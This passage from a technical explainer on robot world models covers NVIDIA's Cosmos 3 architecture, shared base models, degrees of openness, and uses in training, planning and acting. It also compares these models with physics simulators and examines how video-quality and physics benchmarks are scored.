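| GigaWorld-1 | GigaAI and Tsinghua | July 2026 | – | In: images of the planned gripper pose | – | Weights, code, datasets |
| DW05 | Dexmal | July 2026 | – | In and out: robot actions | – | Weights, inference code |
| OpenWAM-Study | Wang, Huang and colleagues | September 2026 | – | Out: robot actions | – | Weights |
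| RoboJEPA | Zholus and colleagues | October 2026 | Up to 8 billion | In: robot actions | – | Weights |
| Praxis-1 | Runway | November 2026 | 27 billion | Out: robot actions | Apache 2.0 | Weights, inference and fine-tuning code |

The models take actions in incompatible formats, so a developer can't test every model with the same recorded commands. GigaWorld-1 takes actions as images. For the robot's head camera, software draws the gripper's planned position, orientation and opening into the camera's view. The wrist cameras move with the arms, so their input gives the origin and direction of each pixel's line of sight. Both kinds of input require calibrated cameras. LingBot-World takes keyboard commands, none of which corresponds to closing a gripper.

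### The two towers of Cosmos 3

NVIDIA's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes a transformer that processes a single sequence of tokens divided into two parts. The front part holds text and any images or video the model needs to interpret. The back part holds the images, video, sound or actions the model generates, along with any frames or actions it should take as given. Each layer has a separate set of parameters for each part, so the design is called a "mixture of transformers". NVIDIA calls the front part's stack of parameters the reasoner tower and the back part's stack the generator tower.

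The reasoner predicts the next token, like an ordinary language model, while the generator removes noise, and NVIDIA trained it with the same kind of flow-matching loss as DreamDojo. The towers exchange information only through attention, the operation in which a transformer combines information from different tokens:

reasoner output = Attention(Q_R, K_R, V_R)

generator output = Attention(Q_G, [K_R; K_G], [V_R; V_G])

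Q, K and V are lists of vectors, called queries, keys and values, that the network computes from the tokens. Attention compares each token's query with the keys of other tokens and averages their values, giving more weight to closer matches. The subscripts R and G stand for reasoner and generator, and the semicolon joins two lists. A reasoner token can draw only on itself and earlier reasoner tokens, while a generator token can draw on all tokens in both parts.

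The prompt therefore affects the video, but the video cannot affect the reasoner's text during video generation. If the generator shows a cup passing through a gripper, the reasoner cannot detect the mistake. To have the reasoner check the result, a user has to run the model again with the finished video as input.

Each model's size is the sum of its two towers. NVIDIA started both of Nano's towers from the same vision-language model of 8 billion parameters, which gives 16 billion in total. Super has two towers of 32 billion each, and Edge, a smaller version released after the initial launch, has two of 2 billion each. At 16 bits per parameter, Super's weights alone take up 128 gigabytes, and NVIDIA's *Cosmos* repository has instructions for splitting them across four processors.

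The generator's video tokenizer is a frozen autoencoder. It encodes the first frame on its own and the rest in groups of four, producing one token for each block of 32 × 32 pixels. A default clip of 189 frames (about eight seconds) at 832 × 480 pixels becomes 48 × 26 × 15 = 18,720 tokens.

### What counts as an action

For a single robot arm, Cosmos 3 represents an action as ten numbers. Three give the change in position, six give the change in orientation, and one gives the gripper's opening. It uses 29 numbers for a humanoid with two arms and 57 for a person's head and hands. Each type of body has its own small input and output layers, and all types share the rest of the network.

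If the matrix Tₜ describes the position and orientation of the end effector at time t, the movement since the previous step is

ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹ Tₜ

This is the new pose measured relative to the old one. NVIDIA computes it from recorded poses rather than motor commands so that robots with different controllers can share a format.

The choice matters when something blocks the arm. If a command would lower the gripper by two centimetres but the table stops it after one, the training data records an action of one centimetre. The model learns what a scene looks like after movements the robot actually made, so a user who enters a planned movement is assuming that the robot can complete it. That assumption is most likely to fail when the robot touches a table or a person.

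### Three uses of one network

During training, NVIDIA adds noise to different parts of a recorded episode. The network learns to recover whichever part is noisy from the part that is clean, which gives it three modes:

- In forward dynamics, the actions are clean and the future video is noisy. The user supplies an image of the cup and a push, and the model returns a video of the result. This mode is a world model in the sense of the formula at the start.
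- In inverse dynamics, the video is clean and the actions are noisy. The user supplies a video of a push, and the model returns the movement that would explain it.
- In policy mode, both are noisy. The user supplies an image and an instruction such as "push the cup to the left", and the model returns a sequence of actions with a video of the expected outcome.

In policy mode, the model generates the actions and the video in the same denoising process. A video of a successful push is therefore weak evidence that the push will work, because the process that generated a bad action may also have generated a video in which that action succeeds.

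NVIDIA pretrained the generator on images, video and sound, without actions. Nano trained on 31 trillion tokens with 1,024 GB200 processors, and Super on 18 trillion with 2,048. NVIDIA then added 61,300 hours of recordings with actions in a phase it calls mid-training. First-person recordings of people's hands made up 67% of those hours, driving 16%, robots 9%, and camera movement estimated from ordinary video 8%. More than four fifths of the robot hours came from one robot maker, AgiBot. The robot data included both successful and failed episodes.

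### NVIDIA's results

The main test of forward dynamics uses DROID, a public collection of recordings from a real robot arm. The model receives one image and 16 actions and predicts the next 16 frames. The scores are peak signal-to-noise ratios in decibels, as for DreamDojo above. NVIDIA trained all the Cosmos versions further on DROID before the test and compared them mainly with Ctrl-World, an earlier action-conditioned model.

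| Model | With action mid-training | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Super | 26.04 | 22.69 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 25.52 | 23.24 |
| Ctrl-World | 22.99 (no Cosmos training) | |

Super leads Ctrl-World by about three decibels, which means its squared pixel error is roughly half as large. Model size does not explain the lead, because without action mid-training Super scored slightly below Ctrl-World and below the much smaller Nano. But the mid-training data included recordings from DROID, so part of the gain may come from additional training on the same collection rather than from general knowledge about actions.

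The score of 26.04 belongs to a version trained further on DROID for forward dynamics, and the list of checkpoints that NVIDIA published in August does not include that version. In June, NVIDIA's repository had five fine-tuning scripts, including one for a DROID policy, but none for forward dynamics.

The test is also short, at sixteen frames. NVIDIA argues that the signal-to-noise ratio is a useful measure over short horizons, but acknowledges that a plausible prediction need not match the one recorded future pixel for pixel.

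In a camera-control test on 100 five-second clips from NVIDIA's internal data, videos generated by Cosmos 3 Super deviated from the requested camera path by 0.99 metres, compared with 2.88 metres for LingBot-World. Cosmos 3 had received further training for camera control.

To evaluate physics, NVIDIA used Physics-IQ, which compares generated video with recordings of 396 real scenes. A score of 100 means that the generated video matches a real recording as well as a second real recording does. Super scored 43.8 when it started from one image and 59.7 when it started from three seconds of video. These scores rose to 48.9 and 63.4 when an automatic scoring method picked the best of several generated videos. Super led NVIDIA's comparison with and without this selection, but even its best scores were far below 100.

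NVIDIA also trained Nano further as a robot policy and tested it on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks. With specific instructions, the policy completed 39.7% of trials, compared with 28.1% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model. With vague instructions, its success rate fell to 20.6%. On 30 May 2026, it ranked first on RoboArena, where people with the same type of robot compare two policies without knowing which is which. Runway has since reported a higher RoboLab score for Praxis-1.

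Action mid-training may shorten a downloader's training more than it raises the final success rate. On a different simulated robot, Nano succeeded in 24.6% of trials after 500 training steps, while a version without action mid-training never succeeded. After 2,000 steps, Nano succeeded in 97.4% of trials and the other version in 95.2%.

NVIDIA lists changing object shapes, implausible physics and "imperfect action-state consistency" among the model's remaining failures. It advises additional validation before using the model for safety-critical control.

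### A few common ancestors

Training a large video generator from scratch is expensive, so most developers start from someone else's. Alibaba's Wan2.2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2.5 are the most common starting points among the models here.

| Starting model | Later release | What the later release took |
|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 (Alibaba) | LingBot-World | Image-to-video network |
| Wan2.2 | Stanford's OpenWAM | Smaller video network, with 5 billion parameters |
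| Wan2.2 | DW05 | Video network |
| Wan2.2 | Cosmos 3 | Video autoencoder |
| Qwen3-VL (Alibaba) | Cosmos 3 Nano and Super | Initial weights of both towers |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 (NVIDIA) | DreamDojo | Video network |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 | AIBuildAI's robot model | Video network |

NVIDIA's flagship depends on Alibaba's work in two places. LingBot-World gets its size from Alibaba's Wan2.2, which has two networks of 14 billion parameters each, one for the noisy early steps and one for the later steps. *Advancing Open-source World Models* gives the total as 28 billion, but only half of the parameters run at any step.

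A model can inherit flaws from the model it was built on. For example, if the autoencoder fails to preserve a thin, transparent tube lying across a table, the tube will be missing from both the tokens that describe the present and the tokens that the generator must learn to predict. Omitting the tube does not increase the training loss, so further training on those tokens will not restore it. NVIDIA kept Wan's autoencoder frozen throughout, so Cosmos 3 would inherit any such flaw.

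Developers can more easily correct flaws in the video network itself, depending on how much of it they retrain. AIBuildAI retrained the entire 2-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5. GigaWorld-1 keeps most of its video network frozen and trains small added matrices, which preserves more of what the original network learned and presumably more of its mistakes.

Ma and colleagues compared several public video models as starting points for predicting robot video, using an average of several quality measures. Cosmos-Predict2.5 scored highest at 0.612, followed by the 5-billion-parameter version of Wan2.2 at 0.595. LTX 2.3 scored 0.578 despite having 22 billion parameters. The starting model seems to matter, and a larger one is not necessarily better. Ma and colleagues did not trace any particular error from a starting model into the models built on it, so the idea that flaws carry over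 is still an inference from how developers build these systems.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share an ancestor. If LingBot-World and DW05 both predict that a cup will stay upright, both may have inherited that prediction from Wan2.2. Praxis-1 would be a more independent check because it was built from Runway's own video pretraining, though it is designed to choose actions rather than to predict the result of a given one. Tests can also share ancestry with models. NVIDIA scored one of its video benchmarks with Qwen2.5-VL, an older relative of the model Cosmos 3 started from, although it also used human raters.

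New models can be derived from existing ones with little compute. An AI agent autonomously produced AIBuildAI's *Robot World Model (Cosmos-Predict2.5-2B fine-tune)* in a single 29-hour run on eight A100 processors. AIBuildAI reports that the model has the highest structural similarity score so far on a standard test of short robot clips. Structural similarity measures how closely predicted images match real ones.

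Licences also carry over from the base models. AIBuildAI's model remains under the NVIDIA Open Model License, and the parts of *DW05 Base* that come from Wan2.2 keep their Apache 2.0 terms, according to its model card.

The number of starting models may shrink further. Runway's *Introducing the Cosmos Coalition* (2026) announced an alliance with NVIDIA and other laboratories to build open world models, starting with a base model. The other founding members include Black Forest Labs, LTX and Skild AI. If they all build on that base model, more products will share its strengths and errors.

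### Degrees of openness

Developers use "open" to describe very different releases. *Advancing Open-source World Models* calls LingBot-World fully open-source, but the release it describes consists of weights and inference code, the software needed to run the model. NVIDIA calls Cosmos 3 "fully open" and releases much more with it, but not everything.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and the Waymo World Model, which simulates driving, are closed models that outsiders can't download. Runway offers its GWM-1 robotics model through an online interface. Users can submit actions and receive video, but they can't examine the parameters or keep a copy in case the company changes the model.

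With weights and inference code, a researcher can run as many tests as the hardware allows and repeat them later on the same model. The researcher can also examine the model's internal activations, as in the Othello and taxi experiments, or fine-tune it after writing the training software.

Praxis-1 comes with code from Runway for adapting it, by retraining either the whole model or only small added matrices. The model runs on hardware ranging from data-centre processors to a computer on the robot itself. The release does not cover repeating the original training on large-scale video.

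Descriptions of what a release includes can be inconsistent or ambiguous. Dexmal promises training code in its introduction to DW05, but lists only weights and inference code in its log for the July release. Stanford's OpenWAM project has public code, but one of its checkpoints is labeled "weights-only" because the download omits the optimizer's saved state, which a developer would need to resume training exactly where it stopped.

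Developers share training data less than any other part of a model. NVIDIA released five synthetic datasets with Cosmos 3, covering robots, warehouses, driving, people and physical interactions. The first-person recordings and driving logs in the model's training data are proprietary and make up about 84% of the hours with actions. Only the robot recordings, 9% of the total, come from public datasets.

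GigaAI also promises to release datasets. Its benchmark collection is already public and contains about 23 hours of training video. GigaWorld-1 was trained on more than 12,000 hours, so the benchmark alone would not be enough to reproduce the model.

Outsiders can conclude less from testing a model when its training data hasn't been released. If the model correctly predicts that a pushed cup will tip, they can't rule out that the training set contained nearly the same scene. If the prediction is wrong, they can't easily tell whether the model had no examples of such a push or failed to learn from them. The taxi experiments showed how much the choice of training data can matter.

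Even with all the data, most laboratories could not repeat the original training. NVIDIA's fine-tuning scripts for Cosmos 3 run on eight H100 processors, but pretraining Super took 2,048 newer ones. OpenWAM-Study worked at a smaller scale that others could repeat, training several checkpoints on 600 hours each with different mixes of human and robot recordings. The model card for OpenWAM's *pretrain_robot_only* names both sources, EgoDex for the human video and RoboCOIN for the robot data. Researchers can compare that checkpoint with the mixed ones to measure what the human video contributes, which they could not do with only the weights of a much larger model.

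## What do robot developers use world models for, and what can a physics simulator still do better?

Robot developers use world models in five ways: to generate training data, to let a policy practise on imagined experience, to test a policy, to compare possible actions while the robot is running, and to control the robot directly. Each use requires something different of the model. To restyle a recorded video, a model has to keep objects in their places, but it doesn't have to predict what a push does to a cup. To help a robot choose between two pushes, it has to show different outcomes when the real outcomes would differ. To test a policy, it also has to show failures as reliably as successes, so that a policy that would drop a real cup also drops it in the video.

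### Generating training data

A robot policy trained in one laboratory may fail when the tablecloth changes. *Xiaomi-Robotics-U0* (2026) addresses this with a 38-billion-parameter model that changes how recorded demonstrations look. The model receives the recording's depth maps, which give each pixel's distance from the camera, and a description of a new background, work surface and lighting. It generates images that fit both. The recorded actions stay the same, so a demonstration of folding a towel on a plain table becomes one of folding it on a patterned cloth under coloured light.

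Xiaomi trained the vision-language-action model π0.5 separately for three tasks: storing earphones, folding a towel and packing a box. One version learned from about 40 hours of real demonstrations per task, and the other from the same demonstrations plus about 40 hours of restyled ones. Xiaomi then tested both on a real robot, with tablecloths and lighting that did not appear in the real demonstrations. The restyled data raised the average score from 36.9% to 63.2%, over 27 trials per version. The score measures progress through a list of milestones, so a robot that stores both earbuds but never closes the case gets partial credit, although Xiaomi calls the score a success rate in its abstract. Under familiar conditions, the restyled data did not improve the score and slightly lowered it on some tasks.

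Xiaomi did not compare its model with simpler ways of altering images, so part of the gain may not require a world model. The actions and their outcomes came from real recordings, so the gain is not evidence that the model can predict what an action does. The model needs accurate geometry, because a recorded grasp no longer fits the picture if the cup has moved by a few centimetres. On Xiaomi's own benchmark, about 79% of the model's pixels had a depth within a factor of 1.25 of the reference, compared with 53% for the image generator GPT-Image-2.

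A more demanding method is to create new demonstrations inside the model. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) had people operate a robot in video that a world model generated at 15 frames per second on one consumer graphics card. The operator sees and picks up a mug that exists only in the video. The model has to predict contact correctly, or a policy trained on these demonstrations will learn grasps that don't hold.

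The team trained policies on 100 of these episodes and compared them with policies trained on 100 real ones. A policy type called Diffusion Policy averaged 87.9% with generated episodes and 90.3% with real ones over five tasks, four of them on a real robot. ACT, another type, averaged 76.2% with generated episodes and 73.6% with real ones, while π0.5 averaged 73.1% and 88.8%. The team describes the two kinds of data as comparable, which fits the results for Diffusion Policy and ACT but not for π0.5. Each real-robot task had only ten trials per policy and data mixture.

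Before generating episodes for each real task, the model also had to learn from about 600 real episodes of unscripted play, which took one person about six hours to record. The method therefore saves robot time mainly when developers generate many more demonstrations than the 100 in this experiment.

### Practising on imagined experience

Sharma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *World-Gymnast*, compared practice in a world model with practice in a physics simulator and tested the resulting policies on a real robot. They started with a policy that had learned from demonstrations. Given one image and an instruction, this policy attempts the task eight times inside the world model. GPT-4o then judges each video and assigns a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training makes the actions in attempt k more or less probable according to its *advantage*:

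Aₖ = (rₖ − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward of the eight attempts and σ is their standard deviation. If two of the eight succeed, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.46, so each success has an advantage of about 1.6 and each failure about −0.5. If all eight succeed or all fail, the team discards the group because comparing the attempts provides nothing to learn from. When GPT-4o labels a failure as a success, or the world model shows a secure grasp that would slip in reality, training reinforces the actions in that attempt as strongly as good ones.

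The comparison used the simulator SIMPLER, which has virtual copies of the robot and its surroundings. The team also tried a simpler use of the world model, in which the policy only imitates its successful imagined attempts. Each figure is a success rate over 50 real trials, but the team gives no trial count for the imitation column.

| Task | Demonstrations only | Imitating imagined successes | Practice in SIMPLER | Practice in world model |
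|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the drawer | 40% | 30% | 34% | 58% |
| Close the drawer | 62% | 60% | 74% | 62% |
| Put the eggplant in the sink | 4% | 10% | 32% | 72% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 8% | 17% | 40% | 78% |

The world model gave the best result on three of the four tasks, even though training in SIMPLER included copies of the test scenes and tasks and training with the world model did not. But the two methods also used different rewards, because the starting policy so rarely finished a task in SIMPLER that the team had to reward partial progress there. The results therefore compare two complete training methods, and a different simulator or reward might have narrowed the gap.

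Sharma and colleagues saw visual errors in the imagined rollouts, but the policies still worked on the real robot, so these gains do not show that the world model's predictions were accurate. A prediction can be wrong in many details and still lead to a higher reward for the better of two grasps. The researchers also warn that a policy may learn to exploit false physics in the model, and they recommend rigorous safety checks before anyone uses such a policy where mistakes are dangerous.

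Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *VLAW* that existing world models are not accurate enough for this kind of practice, because they learn mostly from demonstrations, which contain few failures, and miss small details of contact. They run the policy on a real robot, retrain the world model on those runs, and then use it to generate more experience. The policy's success rate rose by 39.2 percentage points. They attribute an 11.6% improvement to the generated rollouts, so much of the gain probably came from the real runs.

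In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised the average success rate on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The rate rose from 95% to 100% on a task with a toy duck and from 33.3% to 83.3% on one with a cup.

### Planning at run time

V-JEPA 2-AC plans by searching through hundreds of random actions. In a newer approach, a policy proposes a few sensible actions, and predictions are used only to choose between them. WISE, the method in *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026), takes four candidates from a world-action model, each a short sequence of actions with a video of the expected result. It gives each candidate three scores. One of these compares the proposed actions with the actions an inverse dynamics model infers from the video, which can expose a video that doesn't match its commands. Another is an evaluator's rating of how far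 the task has progressed in the last frame. The robot executes the candidate with the highest total, observes the result and plans again.

*Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) gives an upper limit on the gain from this kind of selection by comparing a random choice with a perfect one, using the candidates' recorded outcomes. With four candidates, a random choice succeeds 69.3% of the time and a perfect choice 72.9%. With eight, the figures are 69.0% and 77.1%. Even a flawless world model would therefore add only about four percentage points in the first case and eight in the second in this test.

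The limit is low because the candidate actions a robot's policy proposes tend to succeed or fail together, and better predictions can't help when all of them fail. If four candidates each had an independent 69.3% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 99% of the time. Choosing more varied candidates did not raise the limit. It widened the gap between random and perfect choice, but only because the random choice got worse.

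*Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) proposes also using the same predictions to decide how much of the chosen action sequence the robot carries out before it looks again. The robot carries out more of it when the predicted results of several candidate sequences agree, and less when they diverge.

### Acting as the policy

A world-action model can also control the robot. Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) reports a test of whether ordinary video can replace robot video in pretraining such a model. After further training, models pretrained on web video placed objects with an average error of 16.1 centimetres, compared with 16.0 centimetres for those pretrained on video of remotely operated robots. Web video was about as useful as robot video in this test, but both errors were larger than the width of most cups.

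The table lists four recent results alongside those for π0.5, which does not predict video. Each system's developers published the figures in its row.

| System | Test | Success | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | RoboLab-120: 120 simulated tasks, 1,200 episodes | 46.2% | 28.0% |
| OpenWAM (Stanford) | LIBERO-Long: longer simulated tasks | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| World Dreamer v5-lite | Four real tasks | 78.8% | 65.0% |
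| X-World | Six real tasks, 120 trials | 81.7% | 45.0% |

Runway takes its figures from NVIDIA's RoboLab-120 leaderboard, where FLUX 3 Action scored 42.9% and Cosmos 3 Nano scored 36.8%. With 1,200 episodes per model, the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about two percentage points, so chance could plausibly explain Praxis-1's lead over FLUX 3 Action but not its lead over Nano. In NVIDIA's own report, Nano scored 39.7% with specific instructions, which suggests that the score also varies by a few points with the test conditions.

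The two results on real robots come from *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) and *X-World* (2026), which builds its policy on what a video model has learned. Both teams also tested π0.5, which scored 65% on one set of tasks and 45% on the other, so the success rates in different rows are not comparable.

For OpenWAM, Yu and colleagues measured the effect of video training by changing only the video network that the policy started from and keeping the policy's design and task training the same. The policy completed 68.4% of LIBERO-Long trials with the original Wan2.2 network and 97.8% with a version trained further on more than 10,000 hours of video, mostly of robots and without action labels. They had also changed that version to predict frames in time order, so the gain reflects both changes. On three tasks with a real two-armed robot, such as putting bread in a toaster, the policy succeeded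 in 92.1% of trials, but they tested no other developer's system on those tasks.

The same project provides good evidence that a policy can succeed without making accurate predictions. One version of OpenWAM completed 97.0% of LIBERO-Long trials even though its action network cannot use the predicted future video. Training to predict video evidently gives the network useful knowledge, but the policy hardly needs the predicted video.

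Yu and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict the result of given actions. They ran 16 different action sequences from each of 160 restored simulator situations, then checked whether the model's prediction was closer to the correct outcome than to any of the other 15. A model trained only on successful demonstrations passed this test 21.1% of the time, against about 6% for guessing. Training on the results of varied actions raised the figure to 71.3%. Demonstrations that are sufficient to train a nearly perfect policy for these tasks can therefore still be far from enough to train a good predictor.

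### What a simulator provides

Two of the four tests in the table above run in physics simulators, programs such as MuJoCo or Isaac Sim that compute motion and contact from written equations. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang et al.) uses physics simulators, game engines and reinforcement-learning environments as the standard for judging world models. It lists eight capabilities of a complete simulator and counts how many of 200 papers made each one a main contribution.

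| Capability | What a traditional simulator offers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Asset construction | Separate objects that a user can edit or replace | 38 |
| Physics engine | Motion and contact computed from equations | 34 |
| Interaction | Actions on any object at any moment | 80 |
| Controllability | Exact settings for the scene | 125 |
| Stability | The same result from the same inputs | 80 |
| State feedback | Readable positions, collisions, sensor data and rewards | 45 |
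| Diversity | Controlled variation of scenes | 46 |
| Evaluation metrics | Rewards and true labels for measuring performance | 51 |

The counts measure what researchers work on, not how well their models perform. The survey's clearest evidence of a gap is in state feedback. For the 163 papers that built a system, Wang and colleagues checked what information another program could obtain while the model was running. Of these systems, 45 return sensor data beyond ordinary images, such as depth, and 20 return a reward or a signal that the episode is over. Only the six systems mentioned earlier let a program query facts such as the cup's position, mass or friction.

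Under the survey's strict rule, a generated depth map doesn't count, because it only estimates a value for each pixel and contains no record of the cup. Latents that people can't read don't count either. Six systems qualify, two of which simulate road traffic. The survey is based on what the papers describe, so some code may offer more than its paper mentions. But most video generators store pixels or latents with no separate entry for the cup, so there is nothing to query.

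This makes rewards harder to define. In a simulator, a developer can write a rule that gives a reward when the cup is upright and within two centimetres of a mark, because the program can read both facts from the state. Sharma and colleagues had to use GPT-4o to judge a video instead, and they list its mistakes as a limitation of their method.

Debugging a policy is also harder with a video model than with a simulator. If the policy drops a cup in a simulator, the developer can read the contact force, see that the grip was too weak for the cup's weight, double the friction and run the episode again. In a video model, the developer can see the cup fall but can't read the contact force or change the friction.

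Repeatable tests require control over both the starting state and any randomness. A simulator can restore a scene exactly, so if a new version of a policy does worse, the policy is the cause. A video generator may produce different results from the same actions. Developers can in principle fix the starting noise to get the same video again, but the survey found little evidence on whether world models support this or how much their results vary between runs. Even with fixed noise, a cup may behave as if it were heavy in one run and light in another when the policy's actions change, because a video model does not store the cup's weight.

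### Where simulators fall short

A simulator's state is exact only for the simulated world. A simulated cup, for example, has a precise coefficient of friction, but someone had to choose or measure that number, and it may be wrong for the real cup. Simulators also check that simulated objects don't pass through one another, but this doesn't guarantee that the simulation matches the robot's real surroundings.

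A physics simulator also needs someone to model each object's shape, material and mass and place it in the scene, whereas the world model in World-Gymnast needs one photograph and an instruction. However, Sharma and colleagues report that their model fails on scenes far from its training data.

Cloth, rope and liquids are hard to simulate because they bend or flow in so many ways, and a simulator can only reproduce behaviour for which someone has written suitable equations. A world model can learn such behaviour from recordings. Wang, Syed and colleagues trained world models on images and actions for threading a rope through clips and sweeping up piles of small pieces, without writing equations for either. Each model is specific to one task and works at a resolution of 128 × 128 pixels, and in some tasks the robot's movements are restricted.

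Simulated images also tend to look artificial, and a policy trained on them may not recognize the same objects through a real camera. Sharma and colleagues give this gap as a main reason for practising in a model trained on real video. Their experiment can't show how much of SIMPLER's disadvantage came from its images and how much from its physics.

### Combining the two

Hybrid systems use a simulator to determine how things move and a world model to determine how they look. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Transfer can serve as the world model. For example, the simulator computes what happens when a robot pushes a cup and exports a depth map for every frame. Cosmos-Transfer turns the depth maps into realistic video with different materials, lighting and backgrounds. The developer then trains a policy on the new images, paired with the simulator's record of the cup's position, the contact forces and the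 reward. Xiaomi's method is similar, but its depth maps come from recordings of real robots.

This arrangement works only if the generated images match the simulator. If the cup tips over in the simulator but stays upright in the video, the policy receives an image that doesn't match its label. A depth map also leaves out anything that doesn't affect shape, so the image model could show a full cup where the simulator has an empty one with the same outline.

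The survey describes several closer combinations of simulators and generative models. In RealWonder, a simulator computes how each part of the image should move and produces a rough picture, which a video generator refines in four denoising steps. This works for solid objects, fluids and granular materials such as sand, as long as the simulator can handle them. OrbiSim replaces the conventional simulator with a learned physics module that still keeps an explicit position and velocity for each object, and a separate generator draws the images. OrbiSim is one of the six systems whose state a program can query.

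A hybrid that uses a conventional simulator still needs someone to build the scene, and realistic images do not correct a wrong friction value. PIN-WM, another of the six, addresses the problem of wrong physical values by estimating mass, friction and elasticity from observations. During training, it penalizes predictions that differ from what happened or violate the equations of motion. Those equations describe rigid bodies, so the method does not cover liquids, such as coffee in a cup.

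## Do the predicted videos look right and obey physics?

The most common tests of a predicted video compare it with a recording of what really happened. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but they measure visual similarity, so a prediction can score well even if it shows a cup in the wrong place.

### Picture scores

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), used above for DreamDojo and Cosmos 3, starts from the mean squared error between the two images:

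MSE = (1/N) · Σ (pᵢ − rᵢ)²

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M² / MSE)

Here pᵢ is a predicted pixel value, rᵢ is the recorded one, N is the number of values and M is the largest value a pixel can take. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, M is 1, so a mean squared error of 0.01 gives 10 · log₁₀(100) = 20 decibels. Halving the mean squared error adds about three decibels.

Very different mistakes can give the same PSNR of 20 decibels. If the whole image is too bright by 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. If the only mistake is that the cup is in the wrong place, the error might be 0.5 over 4% of the image, half where the cup should be and half where it was drawn. The mean squared error is then 0.5² × 0.04 = 0.01 as well. A robot could plan with the first image but not with the second.

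Three other scores are common:

- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches, and equals 1 for identical images.
- LPIPS measures the distance between two images in the features of a trained image network, so lower is better.
- Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares the feature statistics of a whole set of generated videos with those of a set of real ones, without pairing each prediction with its own recording.

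The physics benchmark paper *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) points out that PSNR, SSIM and FVD are not designed to detect violations of physical laws.

Scores based on a single recording also penalise a model for representing uncertainty correctly. Suppose a push tips the cup 70% of the time, and a pixel is 1 if the cup tips and 0 if it stays upright. A model that generates videos with the right odds will disagree with the recording 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), so its expected squared error at that pixel is 0.42. A model that always predicts a grey 0.7 has an expected error of only 0.21. Its blurred, half-fallen cup shows something that never happens, yet scores about three decibels better over these pixels.

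Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *WorldPhy*, a benchmark of robot videos, that one starting image and one instruction can lead to several plausible movements. Comparing the robot's path with a single recording can therefore undervalue a valid prediction, just as comparing pixels can.

### Do better-looking models help robots more?

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how good 14 models' videos look with how useful they are to a robot. The videos show a simulated two-armed robot doing 50 kinds of task. Where training code was available, the team trained each model further on 2,000 of these videos and then tested it on 500 others.

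The team calculated 16 measures of visual quality, motion, consistency, physics, 3D accuracy and response to instructions, and averaged them into one number, EWMScore. A few of the 16 have little to do with accuracy. One increases with the amount of movement, and another, "action following", measures how much a model's videos differ when the instruction changes, whether or not any of them shows the right action.

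Shang and colleagues then used the models to generate training data for a policy, plan actions, and replace the simulator when testing a policy. EWMScore had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings of the videos, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Its correlation was 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the generated data and 0.360 with success in planning.

The last two figures come from only six models and two tasks. With six data points, a correlation of 0.360 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.64 to 0.91, so the study can't establish how closely appearance and usefulness are related.

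The success rates are more informative. The team trained the policy π0.5 on 25 generated episodes per task. With data from the model WoW, the policy adjusted a bottle in 45% of attempts and pressed a bell in 71%, compared with 77% and 66% after training on real data. With data from TesserAct, it succeeded in 1% and 35% of attempts. When used as planners, none of the six models had a success rate above 20% on the bottle task or 35% on the bell task.

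The closed models Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 received the best human ratings, but the robot arms in their videos strayed far from the recorded paths. The two models scored about 0.12 for trajectory accuracy, against 0.48 for Ctrl-World. Part of this gap arises because Ctrl-World received the robot's actions, whereas the closed models had to generate the path from a text prompt.

In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) added touch sensing, reinforcement learning inside the model, and tests on a second simulator and a physical two-armed robot. For touch, they extended three video models to predict how a soft sensor on the gripper deforms, and trained a separate network to turn each model's predictions into actions.

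| System | PSNR of touch prediction | SSIM of touch prediction | Insert an HDMI plug | Lift a bottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2 | 21.26 | 0.746 | 100% | 0% |
| Vidar | 13.97 | 0.278 | 70% | 0% |
| Genie Envisioner | 13.36 | 0.456 | 0% | 0% |
| ACT policy, no world model | – | – | 20% | 80% |

Genie Envisioner scored much higher than Vidar on SSIM, a measure of image similarity, but never inserted the plug. Jin and colleagues attribute such results to details like the timing of contact, which hardly affect image scores. The model with the best image scores inserted the plug every time, so the scores have some value, but they didn't predict its failure with the bottle.

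Accurate predictions can still matter a lot. In a separate test, Jin and colleagues gave the action network the true future images, and it adjusted the bottle in 66% of attempts, compared with 32% without future images and 33% with the images in scrambled order. They also found that practice inside the learned models improved policies in simulation, but large gaps remained on the physical robot in tasks with sustained contact.

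### Comparing with a filmed outcome

Researchers have three main ways to test whether a predicted video obeys physics. They compare it with footage of a real experiment, ask people or a vision-language model to judge it, or measure the motion in it.

Physics-IQ, the benchmark NVIDIA used for Cosmos 3, takes the first approach. Motamed, Culp and colleagues introduced it in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025) and tested eight models. They filmed each of 66 experiments twice from three angles, and the scores are based on where, when and how much things move. Using the second recording as the standard allows for some natural variation, but two recordings can't cover every valid outcome.

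In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and found that the reference material also had faults. They refined 57.6% of the samples and improved more than a third of the prompts. When they tested six models on the old and new versions, the two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.46, so about four of the 15 pairs of models switched order. Scores on the original version, including NVIDIA's, are therefore weak evidence of which of two models is better.

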